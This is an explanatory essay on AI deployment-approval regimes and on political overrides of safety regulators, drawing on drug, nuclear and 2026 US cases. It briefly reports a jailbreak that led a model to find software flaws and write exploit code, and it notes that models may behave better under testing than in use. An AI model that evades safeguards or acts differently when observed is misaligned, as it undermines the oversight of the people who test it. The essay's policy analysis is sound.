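# Independence of technical safety regulators from political override in AI deployment approval

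## What approving an AI model involves and what counts as an override

Under approval regulation, a firm may not release a product until a public authority permits it. Medicines regulators around the world work this way, and so do the US agencies that certify aircraft designs and license nuclear reactors. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and the heads of several AI companies have proposed the same approach for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

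An approval regime needs somebody to judge whether a model is safe enough and somebody to permit its release. A specialist agency might find a model dangerous when a minister wants it released, or clear a model that a minister wants to stop. "Minister" here means any politically accountable head of the executive or of a department, including a US president or cabinet secretary. How far ministers should be able to prevail has long been debated for drugs and reactors, and is unsettled for AI. No US federal statute yet requires approval for an AI model. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to offer their strongest models for up to 30 days of government testing before release, but it rules out a mandatory licence, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported. Several bills in Congress would go further.

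### From evidence to permission

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) identify two linked powers at the core of approval regulation. The regulator can require a firm to test its product, and it can use the results to veto the firm's next step. A firm that cannot sell without the regulator's consent will run the tests the regulator wants, usually more than it would have chosen to run. A duty only to report results, like the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, is weaker because no permission depends on the results.

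The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which most AI proposals take as their model, acquired its veto in stages. Under a 1906 law, the federal government could act against a medicine only once it was on sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress then required firms to submit evidence of safety before sale. The FDA at first had only 60 days to object, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing AI models. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the limit to 180 days and also required trials of effectiveness.

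Under such a regime, an AI developer that wants to release a new model first submits its own test results, details of its security arrangements and perhaps a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe. Nuclear operators already write safety cases, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that AI developers might eventually have to produce one even before a large training run.

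Specialists then test the model, or check the developer's tests. They look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, and they attack the model's safeguards to see whether they hold. They then report a finding, which covers what the model can do, how likely harm is and how sure they are. For example, they might find, with moderate confidence, that a novice could use the model to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. To decide whether to release the model, somebody still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, though people disagree about how cleanly this judgement can be separated from the finding.

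The approval decision comes next. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early case for licensing, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) expected that release with added safeguards would often make more sense than outright approval or refusal. They also proposed repeating the assessment whenever significant new information emerged about a deployed model. Withdrawal is the last step. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

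*Certified Safe* spreads these steps over the model's life, following the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying aircraft. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would need authorisation before training began. During training, the regulator would write a line-by-line list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. A model that passed would receive a deployment card stating the conditions of lawful use.

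The review deadline can determine how effective an approval requirement is. The American AI Security Act, a November 2026 bill, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension, and would generally require developers to adopt the agency's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An agency with too few staff to finish its reviews on time would therefore approve models by default. Capacity matters even without such a clause. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues of another proposal that an approval requirement is binding only in proportion to the testing agency's capacity.

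### Who holds each step

One body can handle nearly every part of approval. The FDA, for example, sets the requirements for trials, reviews the results, weighs benefit against risk, and can grant or withdraw approval. Proposals for AI tend to divide this work among different bodies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, favours keeping the UK's AI Security Institute as a source of expertise for a separate, independent regulator, partly because enforcement powers might damage the institute's working relations with developers. A draft US order of May 2026 would have had the NSA run classified tests while civilian agencies helped define which models fell within scope. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, considered the choice of the NSA as tester the sharpest departure from the FDA model.

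Private bodies can also do the testing. Two bills now before Congress would rely on independent verification organisations, which the government would license or accredit to assess models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) contrast these bills with the draft SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing, because there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

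The approval of a new nuclear power station in England shows how technical regulators, ministers and planning bodies usually divide the work. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, the technical regulator, judges whether the design is safe and licenses the operator. Ministers decide whether the country should have more nuclear power and how to pay for it. The Planning Inspectorate examines whether the plant belongs on the proposed site, given its effects on roads, water and neighbours, and makes a recommendation to a minister. The minister then grants or refuses planning consent, so the planning process itself ends in a political decision.

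Planning permission applies to sites, so a planning body can refuse to approve the data centre that trains an AI model, but it does not assess what the model can do. Planning matters to the AI debate mainly as a precedent, a working system in which specialists report and a politician openly makes the final decision.

### Formal and informal overrides

An override is a political act that sets aside, reverses or bypasses a finding or a regulator's decision. Some overrides use a legal power created for that purpose. A minister may direct the regulator to make a particular decision, as US health secretary Kathleen Sebelius did in 2011 when she told the FDA to refuse over-the-counter sale of a morning-after pill to girls under 17. A minister may hold a veto, as the Commerce Secretary would under the draft SAFE AI Act. The decision may also pass to a minister through an appeal or a call-in, as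 planning applications in England can pass from a local council to a minister. The legislature may also pass a special statute for a single case, as Canada's parliament did in 2007 to restart the Chalk River reactor, a source of medical isotopes, over the nuclear regulator's objections.

Informal overrides affect a regulator's staff, funding, ability to speak publicly or position in government without changing its legal powers. Recent American examples mostly concern the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026.

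- **Dismissal.** In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new head to resign within days of starting, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.
- **A ban on publishing.** Officials told the unit in June to stop releasing its model assessments, the same report found.
- **Reorganisation.** By November staff had received a request to report informally to a White House office, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) disclosed.
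- **A budget cut.** In 1996 Congress took $2.6 million from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the sum the agency had spent on firearm-injury research the year before.
- **Another agency's powers.** The Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, an episode that the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* examined.

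Informal overrides are hard to prove. Governments reorganise offices and replace their heads for many reasons, and the accounts of CAISI's treatment rest largely on unnamed officials. A White House spokeswoman said the agencies involved were working closely together. None of these acts reversed a published finding about a specific model. They belong on the list because a tester that cannot publish, or whose staff fear budget cuts, will find it harder to influence later decisions.

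An override can either release something or block it. The Canadian statute put a reactor back into service, while Sebelius kept a medicine behind the counter after the FDA's commissioner had judged it safe for the age group. The direction matters when comparing remedies, because a rule that stops ministers from releasing what a regulator has refused may leave them free to block what it has cleared.

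A minister can ignore a regulator's finding without formally reversing it. A reversal is a decision with a date and a signature, and a court or parliament can ask for the reasons, whereas ignoring a finding may require no action. In January 2013 the Dutch mining regulator advised a rapid cut in gas extraction at Groningen because of earthquakes, but extraction rose that year. A ban on ministerial reversals would not have applied, since nobody had formally reversed the advice.

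### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is legal protection from political direction, such as fixed terms of office, limits on dismissal and a ban on instructions. Actual independence is how far a regulator decides in practice without yielding to politicians or the firms it regulates. An agency with strong legal protection may still be timid, and ministers may leave an unprotected one alone for years because they find it useful. PBS News described CAISSI as an independent division of the Commerce Department in the same sentence that reported the request to its staff.

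A regulator that is independent of politicians can still depend on industry. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that fees from applicant firms pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates those fees with industry every five years, and firms receive regular reports on how it spent their money and whether it met its deadlines. Fees make a regulator less dependent on the legislature's goodwill but tie it more closely to the companies. Regulators also need staff who understand the product, many of whom have worked for the firms and may hope to return at higher pay. A strict ban on such moves can make it impossible to hire good specialists. Through ties like these, a regulator can slowly drift towards serving the industry it regulates, which is called capture.

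The two pressures can also arrive together. A minister can pass industry's wishes on to a regulator as easily as restrain one that has grown too close to industry. Before President Trump postponed the May 2026 order on model testing, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had each spoken to him, according to press reports that Görgen cites.

### How a model differs from a drug or a reactor

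In spring 2026, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the government's plans for AI with the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell had already examined that comparison and found several places where it fits badly.

An AI model can change after release, whereas the drug patients take is the same molecule that was tested in trials. Developers and customers can train a model further on new data (fine-tuning) or connect it to software that lets it use tools and act for longer on its own, and either step can alter what it is able to do. A regulator therefore has to decide which changes require a new approval. The American AI Security Act would require another review after "substantial modifications", but someone would still have to define that phrase.

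Requiring approval only at release also works less well for AI models than for drugs. A drug that fails approval stays on the shelf and harms nobody, but thieves can copy a finished model, and its developer can use it inside the company. For this reason, *Certified Safe* proposes that regulation begin before training, and it lists unapproved internal use among the main obstacles to enforcement. Aircraft regulators certify a design and then separately certify the manufacture of copies (*Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, 2025), but copying a model takes no factory that an inspector could visit. A company also couldn't easily build a nuclear reactor without the authorities noticing. AI regulators may get a comparable signal from the large amounts of computing power that frontier training needs.

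The larger gap is in the science of testing. Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong. They have decades of data on harms such as liver damage, and trials with enough patients to estimate how often they happen, but nobody has a large sample of AI catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell describe some harms that experts can name but cannot assign a probability, and others that nobody has yet imagined. Tests mostly find the problems testers think to look for. For example, the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during testing than in use. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, said that oversight was getting harder as models grew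 more powerful.

Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop and still has gaps. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, firms had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. *Certified Safe* is more hopeful, because few companies can afford to train frontier models and they all build them in broadly similar ways. Because the tests are weak, their uncertain findings make a poor case for binding a minister, and they also give a minister who dislikes a result an easy excuse to override it.

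### Four views of who should decide

Supporters of binding findings hold that no minister should have the legal power to release a model that specialists have found unsafe. Supporters of political control hold that leaders whom voters can remove should decide how much risk a society will bear. Others would divide the decision between technical and political bodies, for instance by requiring both to consent before release. Opponents of government approval would rely instead on private verifiers, insurers, the courts or the developers.

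## How US officials controlled AI releases in 2026

Within four weeks in the summer of 2026, US officials forced two Anthropic models off the market and held back an OpenAI model, although no statute required either company to seek permission. Much of the record is public, including an executive order, company statements and testimony to Congress. Accounts of what officials knew when they acted, and whose advice they followed, come mostly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

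### A testing centre without powers

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025, according to NIST, the standards institute that houses it. In a summary of the announcement by SSTI, an innovation-policy group, Commerce wanted CAISI to be industry's main contact in government, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and run unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. CAISI could not stop a release, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in the federal government or at the companies was legally required to listen to it.

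CAISI's budget was small. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer added half of a two-year federal loan to reach about $15 million for 2026, and estimated that the British institute had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. CAISI's specialists still had a strong reputation in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, who had led model alignment work at OpenAI.

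In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was feuding with the administration over its refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting that label in court. The reason for Burns's removal is less certain. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relayed a Washington Post report that the White House acted once it realised where Burns had worked. CAISI is an ordinary office inside a department, so its director lacked even the protection against dismissal at issue in Trump v. Slaughter, a Supreme Court case about independent commissions. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

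On 5 May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers could hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so testers could see what the underlying model could do. The Commerce Department took the announcement off its website the same month without explanation. Unnamed sources said White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

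### The June order and the halt to publication

Trump had planned to sign that order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other trusted partners, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, according to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR (2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

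Under the final text of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer may then give the government early access and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will receive the model next. NIST has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary, and the order does not mention CAISI.

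The order's disclaimer of any mandatory licence applies only to its section on model releases. A later clause preserves the authority that other laws already give departments, and ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used one such law against Anthropic.

At about the same time, CAISI was told to stop publishing its assessments. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials wanted a halt while agencies put the order into effect. Some colleagues resented Cairncross's growing influence over testing and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

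During the halt, CAISI (2026) still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which it finished on 8 July. NIST's list of the centre's publications, as of November, also includes a report on GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The British institute, AISI, published a joint assessment with CAISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST's list shows no new assessment of any American model, including those whose release US officials were controlling.

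### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government then approved the release, according to one unnamed person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

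Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards on Fable 5. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June.

US export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad, and it also counts giving that technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, could have access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic reportedly had as little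 as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* noted that the users affected included the NSA, which had been using Mythos 5.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily over the following days. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This is Anthropic's summary of the government test, and NIST's list includes no report of it.

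On 26 June Lutnick allowed around 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick's final letter recorded the company's promises to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved US organisations.

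### The reasons for the suspension

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters. The letter gave no specific evidence for this, but Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 gave the concern some basis. The company states that the model can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, and its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. A serious enough jailbreak would bypass those safeguards.

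A government might also have good reason to act before it has proof. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that no one can recall a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for certainty may act too late. Press reports suggested that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That account had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody in government had raised the matter with it. Officials also complained about the company's conduct. According to the Atlantic Council, one told Politico anonymously that officials had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed.

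Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its own tests, less capable models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. The company argued that if such a flaw justified a recall, almost no frontier developer could release anything, because nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. Anthropic did not object to government vetoes as such, but wanted them to follow a statutory process "grounded in technical facts" and said this order did not.

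Hoefer's analysis explains why the two sides could agree on what Fable 5 had done and still disagree about the suspension. Anthropic compared the model with what attackers could already use. A government can instead restrict any model with a dangerous capability, even if other available models have it too, as Haiku did. This is easier to administer than restricting only new capabilities, which requires officials to know what every rival model can do, but it could cover nearly every frontier model, while the narrower approach keeps controls rare. Lutnick published no standard showing which approach Commerce had taken.

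The order's legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate such access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked the power. The law firm accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials a factual basis for fearing foreign military use, but it knew of no precedent for applying the rules behind the order to every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

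### Whether the government's own tests mattered

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report but testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When Jayapal asked whether the export-control bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that the letter had not had an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Commerce can send a company this kind of letter without their formal approval.

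Transformer gave a different account. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do, but the results "seem to have had little influence" on the outcome. Transformer attributed the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick was apparently less influential. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

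These accounts are compatible. CAISI may well have produced an assessment that officials then ignored, or used to support a decision they had made for other reasons. In the exchanges S&P Global reported, Kessler did not tell the committee what CAISI had found or whether it favoured a suspension. Kessler was on the record, but was also defending the department's action. Transformer's version is hedged and relies partly on other outlets' reporting. Publishing even a summary of CAISI's June assessment would do more to resolve the question than further testimony about who called whom.

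### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 in late June. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, the company announced that it would first offer the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it was doing this at the government's request, and it described the arrangement as voluntary.

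Reports from inside OpenAI suggest firmer control. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to The Information. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cited an unnamed source who claimed that the government had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. The request came from Cairncross's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

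The White House cleared the launch of GPT-5.6 after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives, according to an Axios report cited by DW (2026). The model reached the public on 9 July. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" that had led to "many changes" and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). On this account, the review had some effect on the product and delayed its release by about two weeks. But OpenAI had said in June that it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default.

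Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI faced no published order, and neither side has acknowledged any threat of penalties. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two models overnight. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process in the June order. A company can legally refuse a request from officials with such tools, but it may not feel free to do so.

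### From a confidential framework to a public accord

Fall, who had taken part in the talks over Anthropic's models, resigned in July after three months as director. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. That month the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover, and did not name CAISI among the participants.

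Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by its 1 August deadline and briefed companies a few days later. Accounts differ on how much the companies already knew. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans who said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, but The Information had reported in late July that the leading developers were commenting on a draft. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported. A developer outside the briefings would have had to decide whether to join the scheme without being able to read it, and outsiders had no published test for judging a decision to hold back or clear a model.

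In late September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. They committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Days later he created the Super Intelligence Force, whose name uses the administration's new term for AI, to coordinate policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles.

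Deadlines for the accord were set on 3 December, when members of the force met the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor its models for unexpected access to other computer systems. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and an independent committee of its board will aim to have met to review compliance, according to a White House statement summarised by Reuters. The accord leaves checking to the companies' own auditors and directors, and none of these deadlines requires a government finding before a model's release.

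In October a White House official told The Information that three senior officials from the government's AI testing centre, by then called CAISSI, would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

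AP's November report that CAISI was informally reporting to the White House relies on two former officials, whom it did not name because they feared repercussions for current staff. Critics told AP that the centre's findings might be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Defenders argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Being far from power had not served CAISI well in June, but a tester that reports to the officials who decide on releases will find it harder to tell them they are wrong.

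### Which overrides the record shows

The Anthropic letter is the best-documented political intervention of the year. Both sides confirmed the order and its withdrawal, and Kessler confirmed that there was no interagency review. The letter shows that a cabinet secretary could use a general trade power to stop a released model without going through the review process the president had set up ten days earlier. It is unclear whether Lutnick reversed a technical finding, because nobody outside government knows what CAISI had concluded by 12 June. If the government had approved Fable 5 before launch, as the person close to Anthropic claimed, the letter overturned an earlier official judgement.

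OpenAI's own statement establishes that officials asked it to delay GPT-5.6 and that it agreed. It is unknown whether the officials would have allowed the company to refuse, and there is no public evidence that they acted against specialists' advice.

The evidence on the treatment of CAISI is more mixed. Burns's removal is well documented, and it happened before Burns could have had much influence on any assessment. The report that CAISI was told to stop publishing comes from unnamed officials, but the absence of new reports on American models fits their account. Unnamed officials are also the source for the closer reporting line to the White House, although one of them defended the change. No public evidence ties Fall's resignation to political pressure.

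There is no public evidence that a senior official allowed the release of a model that CAISI had judged too dangerous, or ordered its staff to change a result. In the two known cases where officials intervened in a release, they did so to block or delay it. But CAISI has published no assessment of an American model since June, so the public might not learn of it if an official allowed a release against CAISI's advice. Several bills introduced after those interventions would give the testers firmer legal standing, but none had become law by early December.

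## The view that a regulator's safety finding should bind ministers

Supporters of binding findings think ministers should not be able to reverse a regulator's refusal to approve a particular model. The developer could still improve the model and apply again, or challenge the refusal in court. The regulator would therefore make the approval decision as well as the safety finding, at least when it refuses a model. Ministers would still set general policy, and parliament could still change the law.

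### Expertise

Whether a model could help a novice make a weapon and whether its safeguards will hold are technical questions, which specialists who have tested the model will usually answer better than a minister who has not. A minister with the power to reverse the specialists can replace a better judgement with a worse one, so proponents of this view argue that ministers should not have that power.

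So far, the argument supports requiring ministers to consult specialists, but not requiring them to follow the advice. The political scientist Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, defends independent agencies but doubts that expertise alone explains why governments create them. Elected politicians write very detailed tax laws, and departments hire consultants or rely on their own specialists. A minister could likewise take a testing agency's advice on an AI model and keep the final say.

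Supporters can also argue that specialists who expect a minister to overturn unwelcome decisions may start producing welcome ones. The Court of Justice of the European Union called this "prior compliance" in *Commission v Germany* (2010), a ruling on data protection authorities. A minister who benefits from it never has to use the power of reversal, and nobody outside can see that a finding has changed.

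Job security might be enough to keep specialists from shaping their findings to suit ministers. In Trump v. Slaughter, 40 consumer, privacy and open markets groups told the US Supreme Court in a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) that protection from dismissal lets members of the Federal Trade Commission give honest advice that conflicts with current politics. A specialist whom the minister cannot dismiss can report a danger candidly, and the minister can still disagree. If ministers repeatedly overrule findings, even a specialist with a secure job might learn to write what they want, but the argument from expertise still supports protecting staff more strongly than it supports binding ministers.

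### Equal treatment of rival firms

With so few frontier developers, a few weeks' delay for one company can drive its customers to a competitor. Each developer should therefore face the same safety standard, applied by someone with no stake in which company succeeds. Ministers often have such a stake because their governments buy from these companies, want their investment, and sometimes fall out with them, as the Trump administration did with Anthropic.

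The EU court described similar conflicts of interest in the German case. A state government might be a company's partner or customer, might want access to its databases, or might be lenient with a firm that mattered to the local economy. Majone gives two examples from other fields. The first head of Britain's National Rivers Authority, which policed water pollution, allegedly resigned because a minister had pressed for lenient treatment of a textile firm near the minister's constituency. In Germany, the economics minister overruled the competition authority's objection to a merger between Daimler-Benz and the aerospace company MBB. The British story is an allegation, and Majone calls the merger case rather exceptional, so these examples don't show how common such favours are.

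A regulator can also favour one company, especially if industry has begun to capture it. The argument depends only on the claim that a regulator with strict conflict-of-interest rules has fewer reasons to do so than a minister has.

If only the regulator's refusals bind ministers, a minister can still help one company by blocking a rival's model that the regulator has cleared. Anyone who defends binding refusals on grounds of equal treatment should therefore want approvals to bind ministers as well.

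### Credible commitment

Majone thinks the main reason for giving power to independent agencies today is that politicians find it hard to make promises people believe. Part of the difficulty is time inconsistency: the policy a government would choose in advance is no longer the one it prefers when the time comes to carry it out. Economists often trace the idea to a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Bo's *Supermajority voting rules* recounts Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 remedy for monetary policy, which was to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does.

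Suppose a regulator has refused to approve a model, and a minister can reverse the refusal. Delay does the minister 10 units of harm now, through lost investment and bad press. Release carries an expected harm of 20 units, but there is only a 30 per cent chance that the harm will fall within the minister's term. A minister who counts only what happens in office compares 0.3 × 20 = 6 with 10, and releases the model. Society bears the harm whoever is in office, so if delay also does society 10 units of harm, release leaves it worse off by an expected 10 units.

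A few years earlier, the same minister might sincerely have promised to respect the regulator. At that point, both the losses from delay and the harm from release lie in the future, and each may well fall to a successor. If the minister discounts them equally, the harm still looks twice as large as the losses. The minister's preference reverses only when the losses from delay become immediate and the harm is still some way off. A minister who foresees this can keep the promise only by giving up the power to overrule the regulator.

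With these numbers, the minister will wrongly release any refused model whose expected harm is between 10 and about 33. Above that, 30 per cent of the harm is greater than the loss from delay, so the minister will uphold the refusal.

Developers will also change their behaviour if they expect ministers to overturn refusals. Suppose a regulator will approve a company's system if the company spends 5 on extra safety work and refuse it otherwise, and a refusal would cost the company 8. If refusals always stand, the company does the work. If it expects the minister to reverse half of them, the expected cost of skipping the work falls to 4, so it skips the work. Majone argues that newer kinds of regulation succeed only by changing what thousands of organisations expect, so each reversal can weaken the rule for companies not involved in the case.

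The historical support for this view comes mainly from economic regulation. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty American states set up commissions to regulate utilities, which cities had previously supervised. Some economic historians believe the states did so because cities could not credibly promise to treat utilities fairly. Once a company had paid for pipes and wires it could not move, city politicians could win votes by forcing its prices below cost, and companies that foresaw this would not invest. Those commissions protected investors from local politicians, whereas an AI regulator would mostly protect the public from a premature release. The incentive problem is similar, but this history does not show that an independent safety regulator would make better decisions.

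The example also assumes that the regulator has estimated the harm correctly. If the true figure were 8, a binding refusal would leave society worse off by 2. Timing matters too, because if the harm had a 60 per cent chance of arriving within the term, the minister would weigh 12 against 10 and uphold the refusal. A model that helps criminals break into computer networks might do its damage within weeks, so ministers already have reasons to be careful with it. The argument is stronger for rare or slow harms, such as a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon years later.

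A commitment that holds against political pressure also holds when circumstances change. Bo describes a trade-off between committing to a policy and keeping the freedom to respond to shocks. A government facing a war or an epidemic might need a model that the regulator had refused. Parliament could write an exception for emergencies, but the easier it was to use, the less credible the promise would be. Parliament could also repeal the whole arrangement, since, as Majone notes, one legislature cannot bind the next. Such a law could not prevent an override, but it would slow it down and make it public.

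### How far proposals for AI would bar an override

Several proposals for AI regulation call for an "independent" regulator, but none of those below expressly forbids a minister from reversing the regulator's decision on a particular model.

The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, a one-page plan by the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, was an early version of this idea. Blumenthal's office published the plan in September 2023. It would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to register with "an independent oversight body". To get a licence, they would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment and reporting incidents. The plan called for strong conflict-of-interest rules to guard against capture, but it did not cover who would appoint or dismiss the body's leaders, or whether the president could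 give them instructions.

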